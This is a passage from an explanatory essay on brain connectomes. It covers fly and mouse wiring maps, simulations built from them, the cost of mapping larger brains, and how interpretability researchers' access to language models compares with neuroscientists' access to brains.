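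The mouse map includes activity as well as wiring. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a cube of tissue from a single mouse. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then removed the tissue and mapped it, according to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. That paper describes an artificial network trained on the recordings, without the wiring, to predict how the neurons respond to new videos. Neuroscientists can therefore predict much of this activity without a connectome, but someone would then have to interpret the artificial network.

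### Running the fly's wiring as a program

The best evidence so far that wiring can predict behaviour comes from the female fly's connectome. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used it to build a simulation of 127,400 neurons. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Excitatory input raises the voltage, inhibitory input lowers it, and without input it drifts back to rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and changes the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. They used software to predict which neurons excite and which inhibit, and took nearly everything else from earlier measurements. The only number they were free to choose was the effect of a single synapse.

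Researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar and monitored a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections between neurons, it fired in only one of 100 simulations.

For a harder test, they chose 106 types of neuron in the feeding region and activated each type in the simulation and, using light, in real flies:

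| | Real flies extended the proboscis | Real flies didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted that they would | 10 types | 1 type |
| Simulation predicted that they wouldn't | 4 types | 91 types |

The simulation was correct for 95% of the types, but predicting that no type would work would have been correct for 87%. A more informative result is that the simulation found 10 of the 14 types that did work, with one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions overall, and 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

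One correct prediction was surprising because earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the fly tasted strong sugar. The researchers confirmed both predictions by activating the neurons in real flies.

The simulation's failures are also informative. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it had no such effect in the simulation. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that promotes feeding. The researchers suspect that Phantom works by stopping Scapula's inhibition of that neuron. Every neuron in the simulation is silent until something excites it, so Scapula was already inactive and inhibiting it made no difference. The simulation was also wrong about a neuron called Usnea,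 which seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the simulation leaves out.

The fly simulation did much better than the worm simulation partly because its task was easier. It mostly had to predict whether a motor neuron would fire at the end of a fairly short pathway, while the worm simulation had to predict the sizes of thousands of responses. Shiu and colleagues say that the exact firing rates in their fly simulation are unlikely to be accurate.

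The simulation lets researchers silence neurons much faster than they could in flies, though running it doesn't explain feeding by itself. Shiu and colleagues found 47 sugar-responsive neurons that could each make the motor neuron fire. Silencing any one of 14 of these reduced the motor neuron's response to sugar by at least a fifth. Fourteen neurons are few enough for a person to study, and experimenters can check what each one does.

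#### Adding what the circuit is for

A second model combined the wiring with knowledge of the circuit's purpose. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network of 45,669 neurons from the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. The wiring did not determine 734 of the model's values, such as how quickly each type of neuron reacts. The researchers set these by training the network to detect motion in film clips, much as developers train any neural network.

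The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and studied the ten that detected motion best. Without recordings from flies, these ten together predicted correctly whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. A network with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers also did well on this. However, it was poor at predicting which direction of motion a neuron prefers. To predict that, the researchers needed to know what the circuit is for, which a connectome doesn't record.

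Even the wiring and the task together allowed more than one answer. Real neurons of a type called T4c respond to upward motion. They did so in some of the 50 versions, but in others they responded to downward motion or had no preference. The average error at detecting motion was 5.30, 5.32 and 5.36 in these three groups, respectively, so performance alone barely distinguished them. The versions with the right preference for T4c also had the right preferences for two types of neuron that feed into it. A few recordings can therefore remove a lot of the uncertainty that a connectome leaves.

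### The distance to a human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published what was then the largest map of human brain tissue. The tissue was a sliver of about one cubic millimetre that surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy, and its images take up 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so its images at the same resolution would take up more than a billion terabytes.

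Researchers are already mapping the brain of a young zebrafish, which may become the first vertebrate with a complete brain connectome, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*. Mapping a mouse's brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would be a much bigger project. Published estimates of the cost range from several hundred million dollars to more than ten billion, usually over ten to fifteen years. The estimates differ mainly in how much of the proofreading they assume software will do.

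The fly maps show how much labour proofreading takes. Bates and colleagues needed 155 proofreaders and about 38.6 person-years for roughly 160,000 neurons, or about 4,100 neurons per person-year. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 17,000 person-years, or $1.7 billion at $100,000 a year, and a human brain would take 21 million person-years. Mammals' neurons are generally longer and have more synapses, so the figures would be higher with today's methods. But if software cut the labour a thousandfold, proofreading a human brain would take 21,000 person-years and cost about $2 billion, which is expensive but not absurd for a large scientific project. Imaging and storage would cost extra.

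The European Union's Human Brain Project tried to build a working model of the brain. It began in 2013 under the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had said in 2009 that a simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and its management, and Markram lost his leading role the following year. The project ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without simulating a whole human brain. It produced detailed brain atlases, computers whose chips imitate neurons, a shared research platform called EBRAINS, and personalised brain models that doctors have tested in planning epilepsy surgery.

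The main problem, which faster computers wouldn't have solved, was that nobody had the numbers to put into such a simulation. Realistic models of firing neurons still leave many values undetermined even with the best available data on connections, as Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*. In 2015 Markram's related Blue Brain Project simulated about 31,000 neurons of a rat's cortex, but it had to infer most of their connections from statistical rules.

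### Access to models and to brains

Interpretability researchers have far better access to a language model than neuroscientists have to any brain:

| | Language model | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Yes, for anyone who has the files | No. Images show synapses, and researchers estimate their strength and sign |
| Recording every unit | Yes, on every run | Nearly, in a worm's head: 186 of 188 neurons, over many worms. Only a small fraction in a mouse |
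| Repeatable ablation | Yes, of any part, on exactly the same input | Partly. Researchers can silence chosen neurons in worms, flies and mice with light, but the animal changes between trials |
| Identical copies | As many as the hardware can hold | None, although worms come close |
| Known training history | Yes, if the developer kept the records, though few publish them | No. Laboratories can control an animal's surroundings and ancestry but can't record all its experience |

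These advantages make experiments much easier. Testing 106 types of fly neuron requires specially bred flies for each type, while a researcher can ablate 106 neurons in a small language model in minutes.

But brains have an advantage too, because members of a species share most of their anatomy. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from the MRC LMB in Cambridge, reports that the male fly's neurons form 11,710 types that researchers can recognise in other flies, and that fewer than 5% of the neurons in the male's brain exist only in males or have a different form in females. Bates and colleagues could therefore label most neurons in their fly by matching them to already-studied neurons. A fly's anatomy will also be much the same in 2050, so the 44 person-years spent on the male fly's connectome will stay useful. Someone who describes every neuron in a language model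 may have to start again when the developer trains a new model from scratch.

This advantage is weakest for what an individual has learned. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that wiring varies a lot in the mushroom body, which flies need to learn and remember smells, and that some connection patterns there are close to random. One fly's connectome is a good guide to how other flies extend the proboscis, but not to which smells they have learned to avoid. Almost everything in a language model's weights comes from training, so shared anatomy may help least in the part of a brain that is most like a language model.

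### Practical limits and limits in principle

Most obstacles to understanding brains are practical. Better software and microscopes could make connectomes cheaper, and researchers could measure neuropeptides and synapse strengths as well as wiring.

Physics may impose stricter limits. In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, Mark Humphries imagines that explaining human behaviour requires recording a large fraction of a brain's neurons while stimulating many others. If light were the only way to do this precisely enough, the tissue would scatter so much of it that the signals would blur. The light would also heat the brain and change the activity researchers wanted to measure. This would limit experiments in living people, but it wouldn't stop researchers from combining partial recordings from many people, as they have done with worms.

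Researchers also can't map an animal's wiring and then test the predictions on the same animal, because electron microscopy requires dead, sliced tissue. For that animal, they can only compare the wiring with responses they recorded beforehand, as they did with the mouse.

Humphries also considers whether there are limits in principle to what people can understand about the brain. The physicist David Deutsch argues that every good explanation raises a new question about why it is true, so there is no end to what people could know about the brain. But that doesn't make any particular question unanswerable. The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that people may lack the concepts to understand consciousness, just as an armadillo can't learn mathematics. This argument is only about conscious experience, unlike the argument that a brain is too complex to explain itself. It may be right, but it gives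 no reason to think people couldn't explain how a brain recognises a face or chooses a word.
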